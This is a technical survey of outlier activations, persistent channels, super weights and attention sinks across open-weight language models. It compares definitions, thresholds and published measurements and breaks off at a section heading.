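# Systematic outlier channels in transformer activations and attention across open-weight language models

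## Hidden states, channels and what counts as an outlier

A transformer language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every stage, it represents each token as a list of numbers called a hidden vector. In LLaMA2-7B, a model from Meta, the hidden vector has 4,096 entries. Each position in the list is called a channel, so channel 1,415 is the same position at every layer and for every token. Most entries are small, with a typical magnitude of about 0.2 in the middle layers of LLaMA2-7B, but a few are thousands of times larger, and these appear in the same channels whatever the text. Researchers call these large values outliers and have found them across families of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), including LLaMA, Mistral, Phi-2 and OPT. They disagree about whether the outliers come from the architecture, the training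 algorithm or the training text.

Outliers reduce precision when engineers store a model's numbers in few bits (quantisation). A common eight-bit scheme scales everything by the largest value and rounds to whole numbers between −127 and 127. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured a top value of 2,622 in LLaMA2-7B, which would make each step about 20.6 wide and round a typical 0.2 to zero. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) hypothesised that large values may also put training at risk by pushing 16-bit arithmetic past its maximum of about 65,500. A few huge channels can also dominate the similarity measures researchers use to compare and interpret hidden vectors.

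### The path of a hidden vector

Most current models share a layout called pre-norm. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write it out for the LLaMA family, whose design strongly influenced Qwen and Mistral. A lookup table first turns each token into a vector $h_1$. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks, alternately attention and feed-forward, 64 of them in LLaMA2-7B. Each block reads a normalised copy of the vector and adds its result to the original:

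$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_i))$$

The running vector $h$, called the residual stream, is the sum of $h_1$ and the outputs of every block so far. A large value that one block adds therefore stays in the stream until a later block adds its negative. Normalisation does not remove the value, because it changes only the copy that a block reads.

RMSNorm divides a vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each channel by a learned gain $g_j$:

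$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_j = g_j\,\frac{x_j}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} x_k^2}$$

Here $d$ is the number of channels. LayerNorm, the older variant used in GPT-2 and Phi-2, also subtracts the mean of the channels first and adds a learned bias at the end. Both variants divide all channels by the same denominator, so one very large channel shrinks the rest. The squares of the normalised entries sum to $d$, so no entry can exceed $\sqrt{d}$ before the gain is applied. In a model with 4,096 channels, this limit is 64. Entries of the residual stream itself have no such limit.

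An attention block moves information between tokens. It contains several heads, and each head multiplies the normalised vectors by three learned matrices to get queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$. The match between one token's query and another's key decides how much of the second token's value the first one takes in:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} + M\right), \qquad O = AV, \qquad \mathrm{softmax}(z)_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

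The mask $M$ is zero for a token itself and for earlier tokens, and minus infinity for later ones, so no token can attend to later tokens. (LLaMA also rotates queries and keys according to position, which the formula omits.) Row $i$ of the attention map $A$ holds the weights that token $i$ gives to itself and earlier tokens. Softmax makes these weights positive and makes each row sum to 1. The weights must sum to 1 even when none of the available tokens is useful to the head, and the first token is the only one that every other token can attend to. One more matrix combines the heads' outputs, and the layer adds the result to the residual stream.

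The feed-forward block works on each token separately. OPT, an earlier Meta family, has the plain two-layer form, as An, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, point out. Without bias terms it reads

$$F(x) = W_{\text{down}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{up}}\,x)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. LLaMA and Mistral use SwiGLU, which computes two projections of the input and multiplies them entry by entry:

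$$F(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot(W_{\text{up}}\,x)\big), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The intermediate vector is typically three or four times as wide as the hidden vector, and the down-projection $W_{\text{down}}$ maps it back to $d$ channels. SiLU returns large positive inputs almost unchanged, so the output of a SwiGLU block can grow with the square of its input, while the output of the ReLU block grows only in proportion to its input. After the last block, a final normalisation and one more matrix turn the hidden vector into scores for the next token.

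### Four kinds of outlier

The literature uses the word "outlier" for four different objects.

An activation is a single number in the residual stream, at one token and in one channel. Sun and colleagues found at most four activations that were far larger than the rest in a LLaMA2-7B hidden state of roughly 40,000. Their magnitudes were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, against a median of 0.2. These outliers, called massive activations, occur in a few fixed channels at a few tokens, usually the first token or a delimiter such as a full stop.

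A persistent outlier channel is large for nearly every token, though much less extreme at any one of them than a massive activation. Dettmers and colleagues call it an "outlier feature", while Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) call it a "residual sink" in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*. There is good evidence that persistent channels and massive activations are separate phenomena. Sun and colleagues applied Dettmers and colleagues' criteria to LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B and found 10 and 25 persistent channels, none of which carried massive activations. Qiu and colleagues found models with persistent channels and no massive activations. In Qwen3-Next, for example, no value in the residual stream exceeds 38.5, yet one channel stays larger than all the others from token to token. The lack of overlap in LLaMA2 is not a general rule, however, because channel 1,423 in Qwen3-235B-A22B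 exceeds 1,000 at the first token and also remains large at most other tokens.

A weight outlier is a parameter, so after training it is the same for every input. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) gives an example from LLaMA2-7B, the entry at row 2,533 and column 7,890 of an early down-projection. Removing one such "super weight" can raise perplexity, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, by several orders of magnitude. A down-projection weight's row number is the channel it writes to, and 2,533 is one of the two channels in which Sun and colleagues found LLaMA2-7B's massive activations.

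An attention sink is a token that draws a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. It is defined by the attention map $A$ and doesn't require large values in the hidden vector, although sinks and massive activations usually fall on the same tokens. An and colleagues put the overlap at about 95%. Persistent channels are not confined to these tokens. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) observed that certain channels in GPT-2 are large at all positions and most extreme at the first. They argued that attention to the first token might explain the extreme values there, but not the large values everywhere else.

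### Competing definitions

Dettmers and colleagues set absolute cut-offs, as do Sun and colleagues, while An and colleagues compare each value with an average. Other groups avoid cut-offs. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, 2025) and *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) use the ratio of the largest value to the median, tracking how it changes. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) also uses that ratio, but its main measure is kurtosis, which grows as a few values pull away from the rest. Kaul and colleagues use a different version of kurtosis.

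| Source | Object | Criterion or measure |
|---|---|---|
| Dettmers and colleagues | a channel | magnitude of at least 6.0, in at least 25% of layers and at least 6% of token positions |
| Sun and colleagues | one activation | magnitude above 100 and at least, or around, 1,000 times the median of its hidden state |
| An and colleagues | one activation, one weight, or one token's total attention | more than 1,000 times the mean (for a weight, the mean magnitude of its row) |
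| Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues | the largest activation in a layer | ratio to the layer's median, without a cut-off |
| McClendon and colleagues | the largest channel at the sink token | ratio to that token's median, without a cut-off |
| He and colleagues | all channels of a layer | kurtosis of the channels' sizes, from 1 to $d$; also each token's max-to-median ratio, usually averaged over tokens |
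| Kaul and colleagues | one token's vector at one layer | kurtosis around the mean, about 3 for normally distributed values |

Dettmers and colleagues chose their three thresholds for practical reasons. They set the minimum value at 6 because 8-bit arithmetic stopped hurting perplexity once they kept every channel containing a value of 6 or more in 16-bit form. They then set the minimum shares of layers and tokens so that exactly one channel would qualify in their smallest model, which has 125 million parameters. The count of one outlier channel in that model is therefore a result of how they set the thresholds.

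They also measured in a different place from most later authors, at the inputs to the attention projections and to the first feed-forward matrix. In a pre-norm model, most of these inputs have just been normalised, so the ceiling of $\sqrt{d}$ applies. With 4,096 channels and gains of 1, that ceiling is 64, so no normalised entry could reach Sun and colleagues' cut-off of 100, while 6.0 is six times the root-mean-square size. The two cut-offs therefore don't measure severity on the same scale.

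Sun and colleagues call their criterion loose. It gives a clear answer when there is a wide gap between the largest activations and the rest, as in LLaMA2-13B, whose top three are 1,264, 781 and 51. It is less clear for LLaMA2-7B, whose fifth-largest activation, 156.9, passes the absolute test but is about 785 times the median, so whether it qualifies depends on how loosely one reads "around" in the relative test. Other work has adopted the criterion nonetheless, including *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025), which applies it to LLaMA, GPT-2 and Qwen.

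An and colleagues use the mean instead of the median, so the outliers themselves raise the threshold. In a hidden state of 40,000 values, LLaMA2-7B's four massive activations add about 0.14 to the mean, which raises a threshold of 1,000 times the mean by roughly 136. Over 2,048 tokens, or 8.4 million values, the same four activations add less than 0.001 to the mean. An activation of a given size can therefore count as an outlier in a long text but not in a short one.

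The same rule is limited for weights because the largest entry in a row of $n$ can be at most $n$ times the mean, which happens when all the others are zero. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 channels, so the matrices that take its hidden vector as input have 768 entries per row, and none of them can contain a weight outlier under this definition. Its down-projection can contain one because its input is wider. To locate weight outliers, An and colleagues instead measure the ratio of the largest to the mean value within each column.

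### A threshold that short texts cannot reach

The attention version of the 1,000-times-the-mean rule shows the difficulty most plainly. An and colleagues add up the attention that token $j$ receives from all $L$ tokens in the sequence and compare the total with the average over tokens:

$$\hat{A}_j = \sum_{i=1}^{L} A_{i,j}, \qquad \hat{A}_j > 1000\,\mu_A, \qquad \mu_A = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\hat{A}_j$$

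Each of the map's $L$ rows sums to 1, so the whole map sums to $L$ and the mean total per token is $\mu_A = 1$ in every head of every model. The threshold is therefore exactly 1,000. A token's total is at most $L$, which it reaches when every row places all its weight on that token, and under the causal mask only the first token can reach this maximum. A text of 1,000 tokens or fewer therefore cannot contain an attention outlier, however concentrated its attention is.

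An and colleagues tested on sequences of 2,048 tokens, which is long enough for the rule to work. At that length, the first token qualifies if it receives more than about 49% of attention on average. At 4,096 tokens, the figure falls to about 24.4%. It is harder for later tokens to qualify because fewer rows can attend to them. From position 1,049 of a 2,048-token sequence onwards, at most 1,000 rows can attend to a token, so it can never exceed the threshold.

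The more common measure, the sink ratio, removes most of this dependence by averaging over the rows that can see the token. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) computes it for $N$ layers of $H$ heads as

$$\alpha_k^{l,h} = \frac{1}{L-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{L} A_{i,k}^{l,h}, \qquad \mathrm{Sink}_k^{\epsilon} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbf{1}\big[\alpha_k^{l,h} > \epsilon\big]$$

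This measure is the share of heads in which token $k$, usually the first, draws more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of attention on average. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) applies it to Mamba, a type of model without softmax attention, using channels instead of heads and $\epsilon = 0.3$. In a 2,048-token text, that setting corresponds to a total score of about 614. A head whose first token draws 40% of attention thus has a sink by this measure but no attention outlier by An and colleagues' measure. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* acknowledges that there is no principled way to choose $\epsilon$ and favors a value that is strict and not too sensitive to text length.

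Measures without a threshold can also give quite different results for the same attention maps. Kaul and colleagues found that in GPT2-Medium, the first token receives the most attention in 76% of query–head pairs, but 52% of all attention.

### Ratios and kurtosis

He et al. argue that a measure of outliers should not depend on the overall scale of the activations, because differences between channels are what damage low-precision arithmetic. The pre-norm formulas support this argument. Multiplying the embeddings and the output matrix of every block by ten makes the residual stream ten times larger, but RMSNorm divides the factor out again and the model makes the same predictions. However, an activation of 50 becomes 500 and now passes the threshold of 100, so two models that behave identically can differ on whether they have massive activations.

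Both of He and colleagues' measures are free of this problem. For kurtosis they first take the root-mean-square size $s_j$ of each channel over all tokens:

$$\mathrm{Kurt} = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j} s_j^4}{\big(\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j} s_j^2\big)^2}$$

Kurtosis equals 1 when all channels are the same size and approaches $d$, the number of channels, when one channel dominates. With 4,096 channels, one of them $k$ times as large as the rest, kurtosis is about 3.3 for $k = 10$, about 2,060 for $k = 100$ and about 4,060 for $k = 1{,}000$. Beyond that it can increase very little, while the max-to-median ratio keeps growing. In a model with 768 channels, a channel 100 times as large as the rest gives a kurtosis of only about 660, so a larger kurtosis in a wider model is not by itself a sign of more extreme outliers.

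Averaging over tokens can also hide whether a channel is large at one token or at all of them. A channel with a massive activation of 2,000 at one token out of 4,096, and values close to zero elsewhere, has a root-mean-square size of about 31. A persistent outlier channel that stays at 31 for every token has about the same root-mean-square size, so He and colleagues' kurtosis cannot distinguish the two. Kaul and colleagues compute kurtosis separately at each token position, which keeps the difference visible unless the results are then averaged.

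The max-to-median ratio also depends on how it is aggregated over tokens. If one token in a thousand has a ratio of 10,000 and the rest have a ratio of 10, the average is about 20 and the maximum is 10,000. He and colleagues usually report the average, so their ratio is much more sensitive to persistent channels than the figures of Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues, who take the single largest activation in a layer.

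### Which models have outliers

The definitions disagree on small models. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues measured the Pythia suite, nine models of increasing size from the research group EleutherAI, which published checkpoints from throughout their training. At the end of training, the ratio of the largest activation to the median reaches 83 in the model with 14 million parameters, 2,350 at 1.4 billion and 3,200 at 12 billion. With a cut-off of 50, all three models have massive activations; with 1,000, two of them do; with 3,000, only the largest does. The 14-million-parameter model also fails the absolute test, because its top values stay well below 100. Yet its layers show the same sharp spike in a few channels, so Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues dropped the thresholds and tracked the largest activation.

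A fixed threshold can also make steady growth in magnitude look like a jump, because many values may cross it at nearly the same model size. Using a cut-off of 6.0, Dettmers and colleagues reported a sudden change between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, where the share of layers with outlier channels rises from 65% to 100% and the share of token positions from 35% to 75%. The rise was smooth when they plotted the same models against perplexity instead of parameter count. The cut-off probably does not explain the whole jump, since the median magnitude of the outliers also climbed quickly once they had appeared in every layer.

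A definition without a threshold picks out a largest channel in every model, even one with random weights. McClendon and colleagues therefore add a second quantity, isolation, which is the largest ratio between neighbouring channels when the sink token's channels are sorted by magnitude. A value near 1 means that the magnitudes form a continuum, and a large value means that a small group of channels stands apart. In Pythia-410M, isolation starts near 1 and reaches about 17 by the end of training. McClendon and colleagues' own models, trained for far fewer steps, stay close to a continuum, though their max-to-median ratios fall within the range of the Pythia suite.

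McClendon and colleagues also warn that the ratio does not measure the size of the largest activation. The median falls during training, so the ratio can keep rising while the largest activation shrinks, as they observed in their runs.

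## What outliers look like in LLaMA, Mistral, Phi-2, OPT and newer models

Most surveys of outliers cover the same few open-weight models: LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3 and OPT from Meta, Mistral-7B from Mistral AI, Phi-2 from Microsoft, MPT-7B from MosaicML and Falcon-7B from the Technology Innovation Institute. All of them use the pre-norm layout, but the components within that layout differ between models.

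| Model | Normalisation | Feed-forward block | Activation function | Biases | Position encoding | Order of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 | RMSNorm | gated | SiLU | none | rotary | sequential |
| LLaMA-3 | RMSNorm | gated | SiLU | none | rotary | sequential |
| Mistral-7B | RMSNorm | gated | SiLU | none | rotary | sequential |
| Phi-2 | LayerNorm | two-layer | GELU | yes | rotary, on part of each head | parallel |
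| OPT-6.7B | LayerNorm | two-layer | ReLU | yes | learned | sequential |
| MPT-7B | LayerNorm | two-layer | GELU | none | ALiBi | sequential |
| Falcon-7B | LayerNorm | two-layer | GELU | in LayerNorm only | rotary | parallel |

A gated block is the SwiGLU block described above, and GELU is a smooth variant of ReLU. Rotary encoding rotates queries and keys according to position, and learned encoding adds a trained vector for each position to the token's embedding. ALiBi lowers attention scores in proportion to the distance between tokens. In a parallel layer, the attention and feed-forward blocks read the same input, and the layer adds both outputs to the residual stream.

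The first three rows are identical. If outliers differ between LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3 and Mistral-7B, the cause must lie outside these six features.

### Four places in LLaMA2-7B

An and colleagues ran LLaMA2-7B on 100 texts of 2,048 tokens from RedPajama, an open collection of training text, and found outliers in four places.

The layer outputs contain massive activations in channels 1,415 and 2,533, at the first token and at tokens with little meaning, such as "." and "_". These activations appear in the shallow layers, persist through the middle layers and fade in the last ones. The inputs to the down-projection, the widened vectors inside the feed-forward blocks, have extreme values at the same kinds of token, but only in a few shallow and deep layers. Weight outliers also cluster at shallow and deep layers, in the down-projections of the second layer and the last two. This pattern is consistent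 with an early feed-forward block adding the massive activations and late blocks cancelling them. Attention outliers occur in every layer, and their strength varies widely between heads.

An and colleagues then checked how often these outliers coincide. Each down-projection weight connects an intermediate input channel (its column) to a hidden output channel (its row). Weight outliers matched the extreme channels on both sides in 100% of cases, although the output-side match rests on only two hidden channels. The tokens with extreme down-projection inputs also matched the tokens with massive activations in 100% of cases.

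The fourth comparison gave the 95% overlap between massive activations and attention sinks. This is the average share of massive-activation tokens that are also attention outliers in a given head, so it does not measure how many sinks lack massive activations. It is also hard to reconcile with the threshold of 1,000 in An and colleagues' definition. In a text of 2,048 tokens, two tokens can both exceed 1,000 only if together they receive more than 97.7% of a head's attention. LLaMA2-7B usually has massive activations at two tokens, but An and colleagues report that attention to outlier tokens ranges from 20% to 95%. They may have used a lower threshold for this comparison.

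### The same survey in seven other models

An and colleagues repeated the survey on LLaMA2-13B, LLaMA3, Mistral-7B, Phi-2, OPT-6.7B, MPT-7B and Falcon-7B, and found activation, weight and attention outliers in every model. The basic pattern therefore does not depend on RMSNorm, gated feed-forward blocks, rotary position embeddings or a bias-free design, since each of these is missing from at least one of the models.

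Outliers form compact clusters in LLaMA2-13B and Mistral-7B but are more scattered in OPT-6.7B. An and colleagues attribute the difference to OPT's two-layer feed-forward block and its ReLU activation. If only OPT has scattered outliers, the two-layer block cannot fully explain them, because Phi-2, MPT-7B and Falcon-7B also use this design. ReLU could still be a cause, since OPT is the only model in the table that uses it, but so could OPT's training settings or its learned position embeddings, which no other model in the table has.

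Dettmers and colleagues reported a jump in persistent outlier channels as models grow. OPT-6.7B is at the top of that jump, the size at which simple eight-bit quantization stopped working well. The jump is not evidence that massive activations appear at the same size.

In LLaMA3 and Falcon-7B, the down-projection inputs have more pronounced outliers in the deeper layers. An and colleagues suggest that architectural changes in newer models may amplify these outliers. The table offers little support for this explanation, because LLaMA3 has the same entries as LLaMA2, which lacks the effect, and its only entry in common with Falcon-7B is rotary position embeddings. Any architectural cause would have to be a feature the table omits.

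### Magnitudes, channels and tokens

Sun and colleagues made the first systematic measurements of massive activations, using 100 RedPajama texts of 4,096 tokens to locate them. They tabulated magnitudes for LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA2-13B and Mixtral-8x7B, and published plots for Mistral-7B and Phi-2. Mixtral-8x7B is a Mistral AI model in which each layer has eight feed-forward blocks, called experts, and uses two of them for each token. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* adds values for newer models, averaged over 100 samples.

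| Model | Channels | Two largest magnitudes | Tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 1,415 and 2,533 | 2,622 and 1,547 | first token; first full stop or newline | Sun and colleagues |
| LLaMA2-13B | 2,100 and 4,743 | 1,264 and 781 | first token only | Sun and colleagues |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2,070 and 3,398 | 7,100 and 5,296 | first token, delimiters, words such as "and" and "of" | Sun and colleagues |
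| Mistral-7B | 2,070 | plotted | first token, delimiters, words with little meaning | Sun and colleagues |
| Phi-2 | plotted | plotted | first token, delimiters, words with little meaning | Sun and colleagues |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | 588 and 1,016 | 328 and 303 | first token | *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 788 and 1,384 | 301 and 275 | first token | *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* |
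| GPT-2 | 1,591 and 506 | 450 and 389 | first token | *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 458 and 2,570 | 9,057 and 5,757 | first token | *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* |

Both sources cover LLaMA2-13B, and they report the same channels with magnitudes that differ by less than 10%. The largest known values in the LLaMA-2 family are in LLaMA2-70B, where Sun and colleagues found activations above 15,000.

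Outlier magnitude cannot be predicted from the architecture table. LLaMA3.1-8B and LLaMA2-7B have identical entries, but the first peaks at about 300 and the second at more than 2,600. Magnitude also shows no steady trend over time. Among recent models, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found values of about 400 in LLaMA-3.2-1B, while Qwen2.5-7B exceeds 9,000.

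Within one model, the largest activations vary little from text to text. Over 100 texts, the largest activation in LLaMA2-13B averages −1,277.5 with a standard deviation of 14.6 (about 1%), and the largest in LLaMA2-7B averages 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141 (about 6%). Ordinary activations have standard deviations larger than their averages. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun and colleagues add that the affected channels rise together and keep nearly fixed ratios to one another. For example, LLaMA2-7B has four massive activations, in two channels at two tokens, and their ratios nearly match: 2,622 divided by 1,547 is 1.69, and 802 divided by 477 is 1.68.

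The massive activations appear suddenly, first showing up in the output of layer 2 in LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B, layer 4 in LLaMA2-13B and layer 9 in LLaMA2-70B. In LLaMA2-7B, they then stay almost constant until layer 30 of 32.

A transformer's channels have no built-in order. Renumbering them consistently in every matrix and normalisation layer does not change the function the model computes. The architecture may explain why some channel becomes extreme, but not why it is channel 1,415. That has to depend on the random starting weights and the course of training.

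A shared channel number suggests shared ancestry. Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B both have massive activations in channel 2,070, from which Sun and colleagues infer that Mistral AI may have built Mixtral from Mistral-7B. The evidence is stronger for Qwen. *Mind the Spike* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, lists channels 458 and 2,570 for two models built on Qwen2-7B, and Qwen2.5-7B has the same two. If every pair of the 3,584 channels were equally likely, two independent training runs would produce the same pair about once in 6.4 million attempts. Qwen2.5-7B probably inherited weights, or at least its random starting values, from Qwen2-7B. If so, the two models are not independent evidence that outliers arise whenever someone trains this architecture.

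Massive activations appear even when the input is not natural text. Mao and colleagues fed LLaMA-3.2-1B sequences of five tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary. In their example, only the first token, the Czech word "stejně", had massive activations. Meaning has some influence at later positions, where delimiters and words such as "of" have them far more often than nouns do. In LLaMA2-70B, numbers such as "2" have them only in some contexts, including dates.

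### The start token in Mistral and Gemma

Many tokenisers can add a special start token before the first word of a text. Sun and colleagues left it out by default. In some models, whether the token is included determines where the massive activations appear, and in a few it determines whether they appear at all.

In *House of Cards*, Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) moved the start token around within a text and recorded Mistral-7B's hidden state after layer 16. Without a start token, massive activations appeared at the first full stop but not at the first word. With the start token at the beginning, they appeared at that token and no longer at the full stop. With the start token inserted after the full stop, they appeared at both. The attention sinks moved in the same way.

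Part of this result follows from the causal mask, because a start token inserted after a full stop cannot change the full stop's hidden state. The case where the start token comes first is more informative, because it shows that the full stop's massive activations depend on what precedes it. The start token is less sensitive to context, since it acquired massive activations even after a full stop that already had them.

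Oh and colleagues' result conflicts with that of Sun and colleagues, who list the first token of the text among those with massive activations in Mistral-7B, even without a start token. Oh and colleagues demonstrate their exception on one example, so both findings could be correct if some first words trigger massive activations and others do not. Either way, it is too simple to say that massive activations in Mistral-7B occur at the first token.

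Adding a start token doesn't change the positions or channels of the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B, but in Mixtral-8x7B some of the activations move to the start token. Oh and colleagues found that the massive activations in LLaMA-2 depend on the first position, not on the start token itself.

Massive activations depend on the start token most in Google's Gemma models. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) found them in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B only when the text began with a start token. In Gemma-3, they were still present without the token but much smaller. All these models also predicted text less well without it, so a survey that omits the start token tests the Gemma models under conditions they handle badly.

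### Models with and without gated feed-forward blocks

Owen and colleagues tested 18 models, 13 with gated feed-forward blocks and five without. When the input began with a start token, 17 met Sun and colleagues' criterion for massive activations. The exception was OLMo-2-7B, although its predecessor, OLMo-7B, does have massive activations. Gating is neither necessary nor sufficient for massive activations, since all five ungated models (GPT-2, Phi-2, OPT-6.7B, Falcon-7B and Falcon-2-11B) have them and OLMo-2-7B, which is gated, does not.

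The models differ much more in how far they rely on these values. Owen and colleagues set the massive activations to zero in the hidden state where they first appear and measured perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

| Model | Feed-forward block | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | gated | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Mistral-7B | gated | 4.99 | 26 million |
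| OLMo-7B | gated | 7.14 | 15,550 |
| Gemma-3-4B | gated | 6.88 | 172 |
| Gemma-3-12B | gated | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| Phi-4 | gated | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Falcon-7B | two-layer | 10.89 | 110 |
| Falcon-2-11B | two-layer | 4.91 | 5.28 |

Setting the massive activations to zero changed perplexity by less than 0.5% in GPT-2, Phi-2 and OPT-6.7B. Most of the ungated models were thus little affected, but gating does not fully predict the effect. Perplexity rose tenfold in Falcon-7B, which is ungated, and barely changed in Phi-4 and Gemma-3-12B, which are gated. Replacing the massive activations with their average values, instead of zero, left perplexity nearly unchanged in all the models tested.

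Owen and colleagues noticed a weak tendency for the intervention to do the most damage in models where the activations rise abruptly, stay flat and fall abruptly, as in LLaMA-2-7B. In Phi-2 and OPT they build up gradually over many layers, and in Falcon-2-11B they rise in several steps. This tendency may partly reflect the test itself. If later layers keep adding to a value, setting it to zero once removes only what had accumulated by then, so a small change in perplexity does not prove that the model can do without massive activations.

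Oh and colleagues found the five largest entries of the intermediate vector in the layer where massive activations arise, then set to zero the rows of the gate and up-projection matrices that produce those entries. These rows make up about 0.0005% of Llama-3-8B's parameters, but zeroing them raised the model's average perplexity over three text collections from 8.2 to 123. In Llama-3.1-405B, the same intervention raised it from 3.6 to 1,135. Mistral-7B also broke down, while Phi-3-medium, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, was more robust than a smaller model in the same family.

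Gemma-2 was almost unaffected in Oh and colleagues' test, even when they removed the two matrices in that layer entirely. Owen and colleagues' intervention had less uniform effects, raising perplexity only from 6.38 to 7.09 in Gemma-2-9B but from 8.05 to 102 in Gemma-2-2B. Owen and colleagues found massive activations in Gemma-2, but Oh and colleagues observed no attention sinks, so the family is an example of the first phenomenon occurring without the second.

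Gemma-3 has the largest activations in the survey. They exceed the 16-bit limit of about 65,500, which produces infinite values and undefined training gradients, so Owen and colleagues had to run these models in 32-bit arithmetic. Activations in Gemma-3 and Gemma-2-2B also keep growing from layer to layer, whereas those in LLaMA-2 stay level. Both Gemma families normalise the output of each block as well as its input, and Owen and colleagues suggest that this extra normalisation may be responsible. In Falcon-7B and the two larger Gemma-3 models, massive activations unusually occur at words with ordinary meanings, including "polished", "mass" and "cold".

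### Qwen3, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3

Qiu and colleagues looked for persistent outlier channels in four newer models. They averaged each model's attention maps and hidden states over all layers and sorted the channels by mean magnitude. In a plot, a persistent channel appears as a stripe across nearly all tokens. This visual test has no fixed threshold, so its results are not directly comparable with Sun and colleagues' counts for LLaMA2. Neither Owen and colleagues nor Oh and colleagues looked for persistent outlier channels.

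Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has attention sinks, a persistent channel (1,423), and massive activations at the first token in channels 1,423 and 1,806. DeepSeek-V3 has the same three kinds of outlier.

In Qwen3-Next, whose residual stream peaks at 38.5, the persistent channel is number 1,572. Attention sinks are still present but weaker, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to a learned gate that can scale down the output of attention. Qwen3-Next is also a hybrid that uses ordinary (full) softmax attention in every fourth layer and linear attention, which has no softmax, in the others. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) covers twelve hybrid checkpoints and describes spikes just before the full-attention layers, with plateaus between them. These spikes are more prominent in some architectures than in others, so the flat residual stream of Qwen3-Next may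 not be typical of hybrids.

GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight family, gives each attention head a learned sink where it can direct surplus attention instead of towards a token in the text. Qiu and colleagues found neither massive activations nor attention sinks at real tokens in GPT-OSS, but persistent channels remained. Results from both GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next indicate that a model can lack massive activations and still have persistent channels.

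The next table brings the surveys together. A dash means that they did not test for that kind of outlier.

| Model | Massive activations | Persistent channels | Weight outliers | Attention sinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | yes | 10 | yes | yes |
| LLaMA2-13B | yes | 25 | yes | yes |
| LLaMA3-8B, Mistral-7B, Phi-2, MPT-7B, Falcon-7B | yes | – | yes | yes |
| OPT-6.7B | yes, building up gradually | reported at this size by Dettmers and colleagues | yes | yes |
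| Gemma-2 | with a start token | – | – | none observed |
| OLMo-2-7B | none | – | – | – |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3 | yes | yes | – | yes |
| Qwen3-Next | none prominent | yes | – | weak |
| GPT-OSS | none | yes | – | none at real tokens |

### Differences that finished models cannot separate

These surveys show that outliers are common across architectures. They are much weaker evidence about causes, because two trained models usually differ in many ways. OPT-6.7B and LLaMA2-7B differ in five of the six columns of the architecture table. Meta also trained them on different text, with different tokenisers and for different lengths of time. Any of these differences could explain why OPT's outliers are more scattered.

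Oh and colleagues compare versions of LLaMA that Meta trained on different datasets. All of the versions react similarly when the critical weights are set to zero, so they infer that the dataset has no significant influence on whether massive activations emerge. The comparison supports the view that outliers persist when one large collection of mostly web text is replaced with another. It cannot show what would happen with radically different data, and the versions differ in more than their data.

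The three sizes of LLaMA-2 make a better comparison, since Meta trained them on the same text and they share every entry in the architecture table. Sun and colleagues still place them in three different categories. Massive activations occur only at the first token in the 13B model, at the first token and the first full stop or newline in the 7B model, and at many delimiters and minor words in the 70B model. Neither the training text nor the six listed features can explain this difference. Model size, random starting weights and finer details of the design remain possible causes.

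Comparing successive models from one developer doesn't isolate what removed massive activations, because several things changed at once. Massive activations disappeared between OLMo-7B and OLMo-2-7B, but the Allen Institute had changed both the architecture and the training data. They also disappeared between Qwen3-235B-A22B and Qwen3-Next, but Alibaba had both added a gate to the attention output and replaced most of the softmax attention. To find out which change mattered, Qiu and colleagues trained smaller models with and without each change.

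## How an early feed-forward block creates massive activations

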